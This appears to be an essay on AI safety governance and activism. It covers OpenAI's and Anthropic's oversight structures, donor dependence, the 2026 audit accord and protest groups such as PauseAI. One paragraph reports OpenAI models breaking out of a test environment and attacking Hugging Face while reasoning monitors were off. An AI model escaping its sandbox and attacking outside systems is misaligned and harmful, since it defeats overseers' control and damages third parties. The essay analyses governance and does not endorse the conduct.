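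OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to use its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to enforce the mission, but they had not persuaded the staff, many of whom also stood to gain from a share sale that the dismissal put at risk.

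In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on profits and became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 per cent of the company and appoints all its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to agree to the change, and Not For Private Gain reports that they obtained 20 concessions in return. Under the most important one, directors deciding on safety and security "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", in the Delaware terms quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own tests.

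The committee has used this power twice, according to its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested two delays and that nobody had pushed back. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 AI agents took part and that OpenAI needed a week to realize its own models were responsible. OpenAI's systems for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on those tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

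The Foundation and the company also have nearly the same board. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. They are Kolter and Paul Christiano. The Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for naming a second director who is not on the company's board. He also joined the safety committee.

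Christiano's career shows how few people do this kind of work. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the centre where METR began, became one of the first trustees overseeing Anthropic, and then worked for the American government's AI institute under both Biden and Trump. Environmental lawyers moved similarly between campaign groups and the Justice Department in the 1970s. Such moves give overseers expertise, but also mean that many used to work with the people they oversee.

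OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Bracy, a critic of the company's restructuring, writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation has a special class of share that would let it keep control of the company's board even if it sold its whole stake. Bracy wants American securities regulators to examine the arrangement. The special shares protect the Foundation's control of the board after the company goes public, but the Foundation can use that control to protect the mission only if its directors are willing to disagree with the company.

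### Anthropic

Seven OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction on safety. Their departure created a second company building the technology that its founders considered dangerous, and the two companies have competed ever since. David Brower's departure from the Sierra Club in 1969, by contrast, gave the environmental movement a second campaigning organization.

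Anthropic's founders wanted a check on investors. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would in time elect a majority of its directors. The trustees choose their own successors. The company called the arrangement an experiment and allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

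Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its founders gained a check of their own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects most of the directors, currently four of seven, and the founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and in the election of the other directors. Ordinary shareholders have the remaining 49.9 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once their group has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires.

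Anthropic's founders wrote rules that provide for their own departure, which few movement leaders have done. Until they leave, the trust has less power than its four board seats suggest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust also has no say in daily management or strategy. It therefore has to act through the directors it picks.

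The trustees have changed too. The first five included Christiano and Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studies AI risk among other subjects. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the group a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". They may stand up to a chief executive better than specialists would, but they will also depend more on the company's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

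On paper, OpenAI's directors have the stricter rule. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety, while Anthropic's directors are supposed to balance those interests against the public interest. Anthropic's overseers are more independent, because its trustees do not also sit on the board they appoint. Neither structure has faced a public dispute since it took its present form, so it is hard to say which protection matters more.

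### Philanthropy before and after FTX

Most nonprofits in this field have depended on very few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2023, from public grant records, that it had given about $336 million to AI safety, several times as much as any other donor. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has been another major donor. Environmental law groups once depended on the Ford Foundation to a similar degree, but they had found paying members by the time it reduced its grants.

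For most of 2022, AI safety seemed likely to gain a third large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund that February and promised at least $100 million in grants within the year. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to various causes, of which McAleese attributes about $32 million to AI safety. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's whole staff resigned and warned that it would probably not pay many of the grants it had promised. Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud.

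Groups that had already received FTX money were also at risk, because FTX's bankruptcy administrators could demand it back. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several related projects, agreed to return about $27 million. The Alignment Research Center had decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments in this area, partly because so many groups now needed rescuing, and later became stricter about what it funded. Having two big donors instead of one had protected grantees less than it seemed to, because trouble at one led the other to hold back.

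FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic. The administrators sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went to FTX's creditors.

Much larger sums have been available since then. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It is the largest US charity, according to The New York Times, as cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. It had owned the shares for only two months, and it can't easily sell so many before OpenAI goes public, so the figure for 2026 will be a better guide to its giving.

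Anthropic has set aside about 5 per cent of its shares in a fund for public benefit, and each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of their stake. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83, at which the fund is worth about $70 billion and the founders' pledges about $110 billion. None of this money is reserved for AI safety, but 1 per cent of the fund would be twice what Open Philanthropy had given to it by McAleese's count.

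Gifts from the owners of AI companies would do little to spread the risk, because they depend on the price of AI shares. FTX's grantees suffered because their money also depended on the price of one kind of asset. A nonprofit such as METR would also find it awkward to take money from the owners of companies it tests. Even the older donors have ties to these companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round of investment in 2021, and Moskovitz took part.

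### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, along with OpenAI's president, signed a two-page accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), they agreed that each company should monitor what its advanced models can do and whether they behave as intended, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then check the controls, and a committee of independent directors should receive the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

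The accord had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The directors' committee "will aim to" meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

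The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". A company that misses a date faces no fine. Each company will write its own minimum standards, and the auditors will start a month before those standards are due, with no deadline for finishing. The public cannot sue to enforce the accord, although citizens can sue under the Clean Air Act.

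Even so, auditing is the part of the accord most likely to last. Once a company has hired an auditor, the auditor has a contract, a fee and a professional reputation to protect, whether or not newspapers are writing about extinction. Many American companies had their books audited voluntarily before Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 requiring audits of companies that sold shares to the public. The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn its own measures into law. OpenAI has already asked California's governor to add independent audits to the state's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

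Companies pay their own financial auditors, and Arthur Andersen, one of the largest audit firms, approved Enron's misleading accounts before both companies collapsed in 2001 and 2002. Financial auditors at least have agreed rules for measuring profit, whereas there is no agreed test for whether an AI system has dangerous goals. An AI auditor may therefore confirm that a company followed its own procedures without finding out whether they work.

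### Durable urgency or goal displacement

The companies' defenders can argue that the companies have solved the funding problem that defeated most urgent movements. SANE and the Freeze Campaign ran out of money when the public lost interest or their donors lost hope. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from customers, most of whom are not thinking about catastrophe, and can spend some of it on safety research even when public interest is low. Anthropic argued in 2023 that useful safety research requires the most advanced models, which only a commercially successful company can afford to build. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claims that the company's structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

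In the opposite account, which Michels would have recognized, an organization needs money to pursue its aim and ends up pursuing the money. OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit so that investors would not direct its work, but it now plans to sell shares to the public. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the company removed safety from the wording of its mission and dissolved four safety teams in about two years. Four dissolved teams prove little on their own, because a company can reorganize a team without abandoning its work. OpenAI's failure to monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence, because the company had said that such monitoring was important.

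Anthropic faces a similar charge. Mowshowitz reads its share prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. By his account, Anthropic says it will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. A prospectus is a legal document for investors, and lawyers would have cut anything that sounded like a plan to forgo profits. But the company must now pay tens of billions of dollars for computing within a year, which will put pressure on its decisions whatever its founders believe.

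Both companies do some of the movement's work but also do what the movement warned about, so their survival does not show whether the movement succeeded. The public evidence of goal displacement is stronger for OpenAI, whose main remaining safeguards are conditions that two attorneys general obtained from it. Anthropic's founders designed their own safeguards, but the trust has not yet publicly opposed the founders. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and why the two delays requested by its safety committee happened. A delay of two days would mean very little, but a delay of several months while a rival's model was already on sale would be good evidence that the mission still governs the company.

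## Public campaigns on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Institutes and companies working on AI safety rely on donors, customers or governments and have almost no ordinary members. For years, people who feared advanced AI mostly tried to influence it from jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how some of them then turned to marches, hunger strikes and public campaigns, much as climate activists had. The table compares six of the resulting groups.

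| Group | Main work | Organization | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Protests, training, letters to politicians | National groups under a small paid team | A pause on the most powerful AI, by treaty |
| PauseAI US | Volunteers' meetings with congressional offices | Three employees and local volunteers | A pause |
| Humans in Control | Community talks, questions to candidates | Paid staff who train volunteer leaders | A treaty against AI that people cannot control |
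| ControlAI | Briefings for legislators | Professional staff | A ban on superintelligent AI |
| Stop AI | Blockades and other civil disobedience | A small group of activists | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI |
| Pull the Plug | Marches in Britain | A new activist group | Action on harms that AI already causes |

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on Discord, an online chat service, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. Volunteers ran nearly everything for the next two years. Sometimes a national group formed around one person who handed out leaflets or wrote to politicians. These groups were fragile, and some ended because one or two people became busy or moved away, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds from June 2026. Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's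 chief executive, so the appeal is a good source on how the group works but a weaker one on its effectiveness.

PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year, and had groups in more than 15 countries. The nuclear freeze campaign's national office had about $4 million a year at its peak, in today's money. PauseAI's leaders wrote in a funding appeal that their money would run out in October 2026. They needed $300,000 a year to keep the paid team, about $1 million to grow as planned and $3.5 million to expand in every area. It is unclear whether the appeal succeeded or how PauseAI has paid its staff since October.

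By then PauseAI had become much more formal. About twenty people had shared the leadership, with different ones at each meeting, until a small paid team replaced them in December 2025 and Meindertsma moved to the board. Fournes, who had worked in machine learning for ten years, had spent two years as an unpaid full-time organizer, mostly building the French chapter.

PauseAI (2026) set out the new structure in a charter that March. Informal local groups can become chapters once they have a core team and have shown they can run sustained campaigns. Chapters must accept the same mission, public positions and code of conduct, but they decide most other things for themselves. PauseAI says that national groups typically have their own legal entity, website and social media accounts, and that most are run by volunteers. They can apply to the global office for small grants, but it encourages them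 to raise their own money.

The global office licenses the name to chapters and can take it back. Important press enquiries go to its communications director, and the office also plans to take control of the chapters' web domains and social media channels. Chapter leaders can advise the global team through a council, but the appeal describes no way for them to overrule it, a problem the Sunrise Movement's hubs also had.

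The French chapter is the best evidence that parts of PauseAI could outlast its global office. It has more than a hundred paying members, pays its own staff, and started ten local groups in the first half of 2026. Many freeze chapters survived the national campaign on a similar basis. Other PauseAI chapters have built relationships with officials, such as the German chapter, which has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. But committed people are few. In early 2026 the British chapter's organizer counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably turned up when asked.

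### The break with PauseAI US

PauseAI US shared PauseAI's name and main demand, and PauseAI once listed Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, among the leaders of its national chapters. But PauseAI US was legally separate and had its own donors. Elmore put the US group's yearly budget at about $440,000, more than twice what PauseAI had spent in an average year.

Elmore believes that working for a company that builds advanced AI is morally wrong, and often criticizes particular people on social media, including some who work on AI safety outside those companies. One of them wrote below PauseAI's appeal that he would not donate to PauseAI US while Elmore was there, or to PauseAI while it shared the name and was not more open about the two groups' early ties. A PauseAI US employee replied that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise. Another reader thought the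 public would credit or blame each group for what the other did, whatever disclaimers they published.

Some time after June, PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI's leaders wrote of their opponents, "We do not attack their character." They argued that such attacks conflicted with their commitment to nonviolence and would not win over the people they needed.

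Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be frantic to cut ties, and would probably change its name to do so. Others thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as violence, since people need to judge whom they can trust. One commenter suggested that organizations should stick to what they can verify, such as a company's broken commitment, and leave judgments of character to individuals. PauseAI could then criticize companies harshly without making every volunteer answer for one leader's opinion of a person. Lewis Tappan had a similar worry in 1840, when newspapers reported Garrison's resolutions as the views of the whole antislavery society.

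PauseAI's power to revoke the American group's licence was of little use. The charter came years after that group had begun using the name, and a group with its own staff, donors and legal identity can carry on without approval from abroad. Greenpeace settled a similar dispute in 1979, but its richer offices had money to offer, whereas PauseAI was poorer than the group it wanted to restrain. The break leaves PauseAI without its former partner in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. The quarrel was about conduct, and both groups still want a pause, so supporters who care only about that goal must choose between them or give to both.

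### Volunteers and legislators

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 and handed it over on 10 August to Jon Warnow, who had co-founded 350.org and worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. The group said it now needed someone who could build a grassroots organization over several years, and that Warnow had much more experience of this than Gates. Founders often stay until a board forces them out, as happened to David Brower twice, so an early and friendly handover is a good sign, though it also means the group has had two directors in its first year.

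The organization has two legal entities because American tax law limits what charities can do in politics. One is a charity that pays for public education, training and chapters. The other can work with candidates, and gifts to it are not tax-deductible. Friends of the Earth had a similar structure.

Paid staff at Humans in Control train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead teams of their own. Most of this work is in states that vote early in the presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who have not yet settled their views on AI. The group wants the winner of the 2028 election to act in early 2029. By approaching candidates in both parties, it may avoid the exhaustion that the freeze campaign suffered after the 1984 election. Its plan depends on 2029 not being too late, which many people in AI safety doubt.

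ControlAI, based in London, briefs legislators one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Da Rui and Fournes argue that briefings are not enough, because a convinced politician may still have no reason to act. At their conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes were raising money to build that support, so they had an interest in telling the story, but Skocpol said much the same about the American climate bill.

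### Civil disobedience and hunger strikes

Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested several of them. Elmore has written that she removed Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Lobbyists and lawbreakers therefore had separate organizations, as they did in 1957 with SANE and the Committee for Nonviolent Action.

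In November 2025 Stop AI, a group committed to nonviolence, broke with one of its co-founders. The group said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. Fearing that he might try to harm employees of AI companies, it warned the police and the companies. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. Stop AI acted quickly, but as a small group with no formal disciplinary process, it had few ways to deal with the problem earlier. PauseAI's policy is to dissociate itself publicly from anyone who advocates violence and to refuse to work with them.

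The first well-known hunger strike over AI began in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, who had helped found Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and others fasted outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Several publications covered the strike, but neither company responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

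Police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company began selling shares to the public (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike there to demand that the company stop "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that other demands included spending at least 80 per cent of the company's cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

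Callender listed eight conditions and promised to end the hunger strike if any one was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) highlights a demand for a warning that AI might kill everyone. That demand is much easier to grant than an end to AI development, so Callender had given both sides a feasible way to end the strike. On 2 December the strike was in its tenth day.

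Few people in AI safety take drastic measures. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent they think the danger is and how willing they are to take such measures. In the discussion of PauseAI US, one member of the community commented that people who truly felt their lives were in danger would at the very least protest. Campaigners who ask AI researchers only to debate the risk or support a pause may therefore convince listeners that the fear is not real.

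Others think most drastic measures don't work. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), one commenter argued that the 2025 strike would impress only people who already agreed with it. They also feared that praise would encourage others to harm themselves, and asked the moderators to act on the post. Another commenter was undecided about hunger strikes but thought effective altruists dismissed them too quickly.

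A person who thinks AI may kill everyone still has no reason to fast if they expect a fast to change nothing. The silence of both companies in 2025 supports that expectation, although a strike might also bring in recruits or donors, and nobody seems to have counted those. The commenter's point about listeners is harder to answer, because most people judge how frightened somebody is by what that person does and are unlikely to ask what effect the person expects each tactic to have.

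### One demand or a wide coalition

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand". PauseAI wants to prevent catastrophe, and its leaders say they would support a better way to do that than a pause. They organize around a pause because volunteers cannot rally behind a long list of policies. The freeze campaign's organizers also chose a single demand.

But not all recruits join because of that demand. A director of PauseAI's Australian chapter estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. The chapter accepts them but still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians. PauseAI also uses everyday worries to reach people. One of its 2026 campaigns started with the fear of losing jobs. In France, that campaign brought in six partner organizations and led to an estimated 1,000 or more emails to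 officials.

In February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in London past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By PauseAI's estimate of 300 people, it was the largest protest about AI safety so far. Pull the Plug estimated 500. PauseAI's British chapter said each group supplied about half the marchers, so PauseAI's own turnout may have been nearer 150. People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction had often treated each other as rivals for attention. Da Rui and Fournes report that many who came because of present harms supported a pause by the end of the day, but do not say how many or whether those people later joined.

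Much broader alliances formed the same year. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, is meant to keep people in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. Support from both religious conservatives and progressives may help AI safety avoid the partisanship that overtook environmentalism. But an endorsement requires very little from an organization, unlike a seat on the steering committee of Health Care for America Now.

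The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organizations and a wide range of aims. Its projects include coordinating policy, working with countries other than the United States and China, and designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". People who want a pause can work with people who want to build better AI as long as they don't have to choose between those goals, but they may disagree when a legislature considers a specific bill.

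Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a long-standing fear in AI safety that everyday concerns will push extinction risk out of legislation altogether. It also describes the opposite view, that worries about jobs and surveillance will get extinction risk onto the agenda. Both could be true at different times. If a law on chatbots and children passed, an AI coalition might lose much of its support, as SANE did after the test ban treaty. The law would be a real gain for many of the coalition's members, but it would not affect the most dangerous systems.

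Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, has proposed a group called Firebell that would avoid this by asking for almost nothing except agreement. Members would endorse one statement, that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency, and then spread the word, possibly by ringing bells. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, expects a single statement to limit drift in the message and make it easier to police. The group would make no policy demand, so a partial concession could not satisfy it. But members would have little to do except recruit, and the climate campaigners' experience suggests that they would soon want to know what the recruiting is meant to achieve.

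### The case that these groups need money

On 25 November 2026 Gates, the founder of Humans in Control, argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates wrote that the time left to slow AI down was probably short and that money would be useful within weeks, not months. Groups short of money can also become too cautious to act on good opportunities. The article is mostly a list of organizations, most of which wrote their own descriptions, and nobody checked these independently. Gates no longer runs Humans in Control but is still not a neutral judge.

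PauseAI's accounts support the basic claim. The Audacious Project's 2024 commitment to METR alone was about 28 times what PauseAI had spent in three years. By October 2026, political action committees that favour AI safety had also become a major source of election funding, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. A committee can spend a large gift on advertisements within weeks, while a chapter needs somebody to hold meetings for years. Donors who expect a catastrophe soon may reasonably prefer advertisements, even though they don't build a lasting membership.

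None of this proves that more money would have produced more members. Some donors may have decided that PauseAI would not succeed, and others may have had political reasons for not giving. One commenter on the break with PauseAI US claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away much of Jaan Tallinn's money, had blocked grants to all advocacy groups. If so, a single funder's rule could have excluded most of the groups in the table, whatever their merits.

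Many of the people who are most worried about AI and have money to give are employees of the companies that build it. Humans in Control accepts gifts from these employees but not from the companies' founders or top executives. This policy excludes the donors whose influence would be hardest to resist, but employees' gifts may still depend on the price of AI shares. Membership dues do not depend on share prices, but few of these groups have many paying members.

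### What three years can show

PauseAI and Humans in Control have both already changed leaders without a public fight. PauseAI also has written rules, paid staff in France and chapters that meet regularly with officials. In the studies of peace and environmental groups, formal structure and contact with officials were among the better signs that a group would last. PauseAI reports about 200 volunteer applications a month, but that is weaker evidence because young organizations normally attract enthusiasm while the news is alarming.

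Nobody yet knows how these groups would cope with a fall in public concern, because AI has become more powerful and more prominent every year since they began. None has had to carry on after winning a major law. Several have members who expect a catastrophe within a few years, and that period has not yet ended. The freeze campaign also looked healthy after two years, but it was exhausted less than three years later.

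Of the figures that are missing, the number of volunteers who stay would be the most useful. PauseAI could not count the participants in its campaigns until early 2026, when it introduced a tool for emailing politicians, so it has little to compare its 2026 numbers with. Humans in Control has set itself the stricter test of whether its volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that keep going without close direction from staff. Its leaders think it is too early to tell.

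## What the record implies for AI safety organizations

Several people have searched the history of protest for lessons about AI. Most asked whether protest changes policy rather than whether the organizations behind it last.

### Harrison's case studies

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, then on a summer research programme about existential risk, looked for cases in which protesters had helped to hold back a powerful technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity always spread eventually. Harrison thought electricity was a poor comparison for AI, because neither giant companies nor rival governments drove its early development. Harrison instead chose six technologies, most of which had powerful backers, and estimated how much protest had raised the probability of each event in the table.

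| Event | Increase due to protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Britain's tougher climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| European halt to new genetically modified (GM) crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move toward arms control | 20–40 |
| The arms treaties that followed | 5–15 |
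| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs | 1–10 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build them | 1–15 |

Apart from GM crops, each case got only two to five hours of research, so these are informed guesses. The British figure looks too high if it refers to the net zero target, since ministers had asked for advice on the target before Extinction Rebellion launched. Harrison had taken part in AI protests and chose cases in which the protesters mostly got something they wanted. A reader objected that governments see AI as essential to competing with each other, as they once saw railways. Harrison replied that some politicians had thought the same of nuclear weapons.

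Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and surveyed six historians. European activists had questioned the technology since the 1980s, before most people had heard of it. Mad cow disease in 1996 and Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997 had nothing to do with GM food, but newspapers then turned hostile to it, and opposition in Britain rose from 33 to 51 per cent in three years. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients. Several governments, some with Green parties in their coalitions, imposed their own bans, and by 1999 Europe had stopped approving new crops. The rules that followed have lasted. In 2018 European farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, against more than 70 million in the United States.

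The activists could use those events partly because they had organized beforehand. Harrison found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people, so a small movement may be enough if it has allies in government. In 2023 Harrison thought a lack of such allies was the main obstacle to an AI pause, but was somewhat reassured that the biotechnology industry had spent more on lobbying than the AI industry. That comparison is no longer reassuring. American biotechnology companies spent about $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Transformer reports that by April 2026 Leading the Future, a single network of political committees backed by AI investors and executives, claimed to have raised as much.

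None of Harrison's estimates measures whether a movement survived. Harrison credits the nuclear freeze campaign with 20 to 40 points of Reagan's shift, yet the campaign had exhausted its money and volunteers by the end of 1984.

### The argument over a mass movement

Social Change Lab, the British group whose researchers studied Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade, wants a mass movement on AI. In a passage quoted by Transformer, *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) argues that social movements may suit a technology that develops quickly and unpredictably. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article by the same group in Waging Nonviolence, says a movement needs shared grievances, a galvanizing event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. It concedes that climate activists organized for decades before Greta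 Thunberg's strike and warns that AI campaigners have little time, but it doesn't explain how they could fit decades of organizing into a few years.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that trying to build one would probably do harm. He expects useful safety policy to keep changing as the technology does. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, its demand would have been unworkable by the time he wrote, and members who had joined for that demand might have seen any change to it as betrayal. More popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies, could also take over such a movement.

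Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he thinks they did so because the public opposition looked genuine. If AI safety donors had organized it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. He would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organization that works on laws against sexual images of children.

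The abolitionists' opponents made a similar accusation. A Boston newspaper correctly called George Thompson a hired man, but the antislavery societies kept multiplying. Paid organizers are a weakness mainly when nobody would turn up without them. A chapter whose members pay dues and run their own meetings can answer Leicht well, unlike an email campaign funded by one donor.

His point about changing demands is stronger. One reply is to campaign for an institution that can revise its own rules. Britain's Climate Change Act lets Parliament set new limits every five years on expert advice. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, makes a similar case using Britain's Online Safety Act. The regulator can extend its codes without a new law, and the Act survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures because protecting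 children had support in every party. The essay proposes that the public make an issue impossible to ignore and that experts do the drafting. Da Rui and Fournes propose a very similar division of labour, in which briefers make the argument and constituents show that votes depend on it.

The essay also reports a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored their willingness to act on an index. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The scale seems to be relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 per cent would act. Still, the ranking suggests that groups that lead with extinction will have a harder time getting the public to act. Legislators may respond differently, since ControlAI, with a team of three, won over more than a hundred British parliamentarians by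 warning of extinction.

Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* requests $52,750 to test messages and mentions that the group has influenced hundreds of thousands of dollars in grants to movements. The group therefore has a stake in movements as well as expertise, though a randomized trial is harder to slant than an essay.

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart, which is difficult when both have the same funders. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack at once, but news coverage had already named it. Transformer argues that organizing gives angry people a better outlet than violence. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it in AI activism.

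A broad movement has begun to form anyway. On 20 October 2026 activists held a national walkout in the United States. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Sunrise Movement, a nurses' union and Humans in Control among the partners. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that the protesters also wanted Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully, a demand that many supporters of AI development could accept. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports about 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November, over three times PauseAI's estimate for its February march. On 5 December Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds more through London, partly to oppose new data centres on environmental grounds. Leicht predicted this drift. Because such a movement now exists, AI safety organizations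 can only decide how closely to work with it.

### How AI differs from the earlier causes

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British chapter, is encouraged by how quickly British abolitionists changed public opinion. Transformer notes that they still needed twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery, while many people in AI safety expect the decisive events within five years. The American Missionary Association was fifteen years old when the Civil War gave it its main work, and the sabbath-keeping Adventists took nineteen years to form a General Conference. Some groups won faster. The Environmental Defense Fund won a near-total ban on DDT five years after it was incorporated, and Friends of the Earth got its climate law in three. Both asked an existing court or parliament to act, which takes less time than building a new institution.

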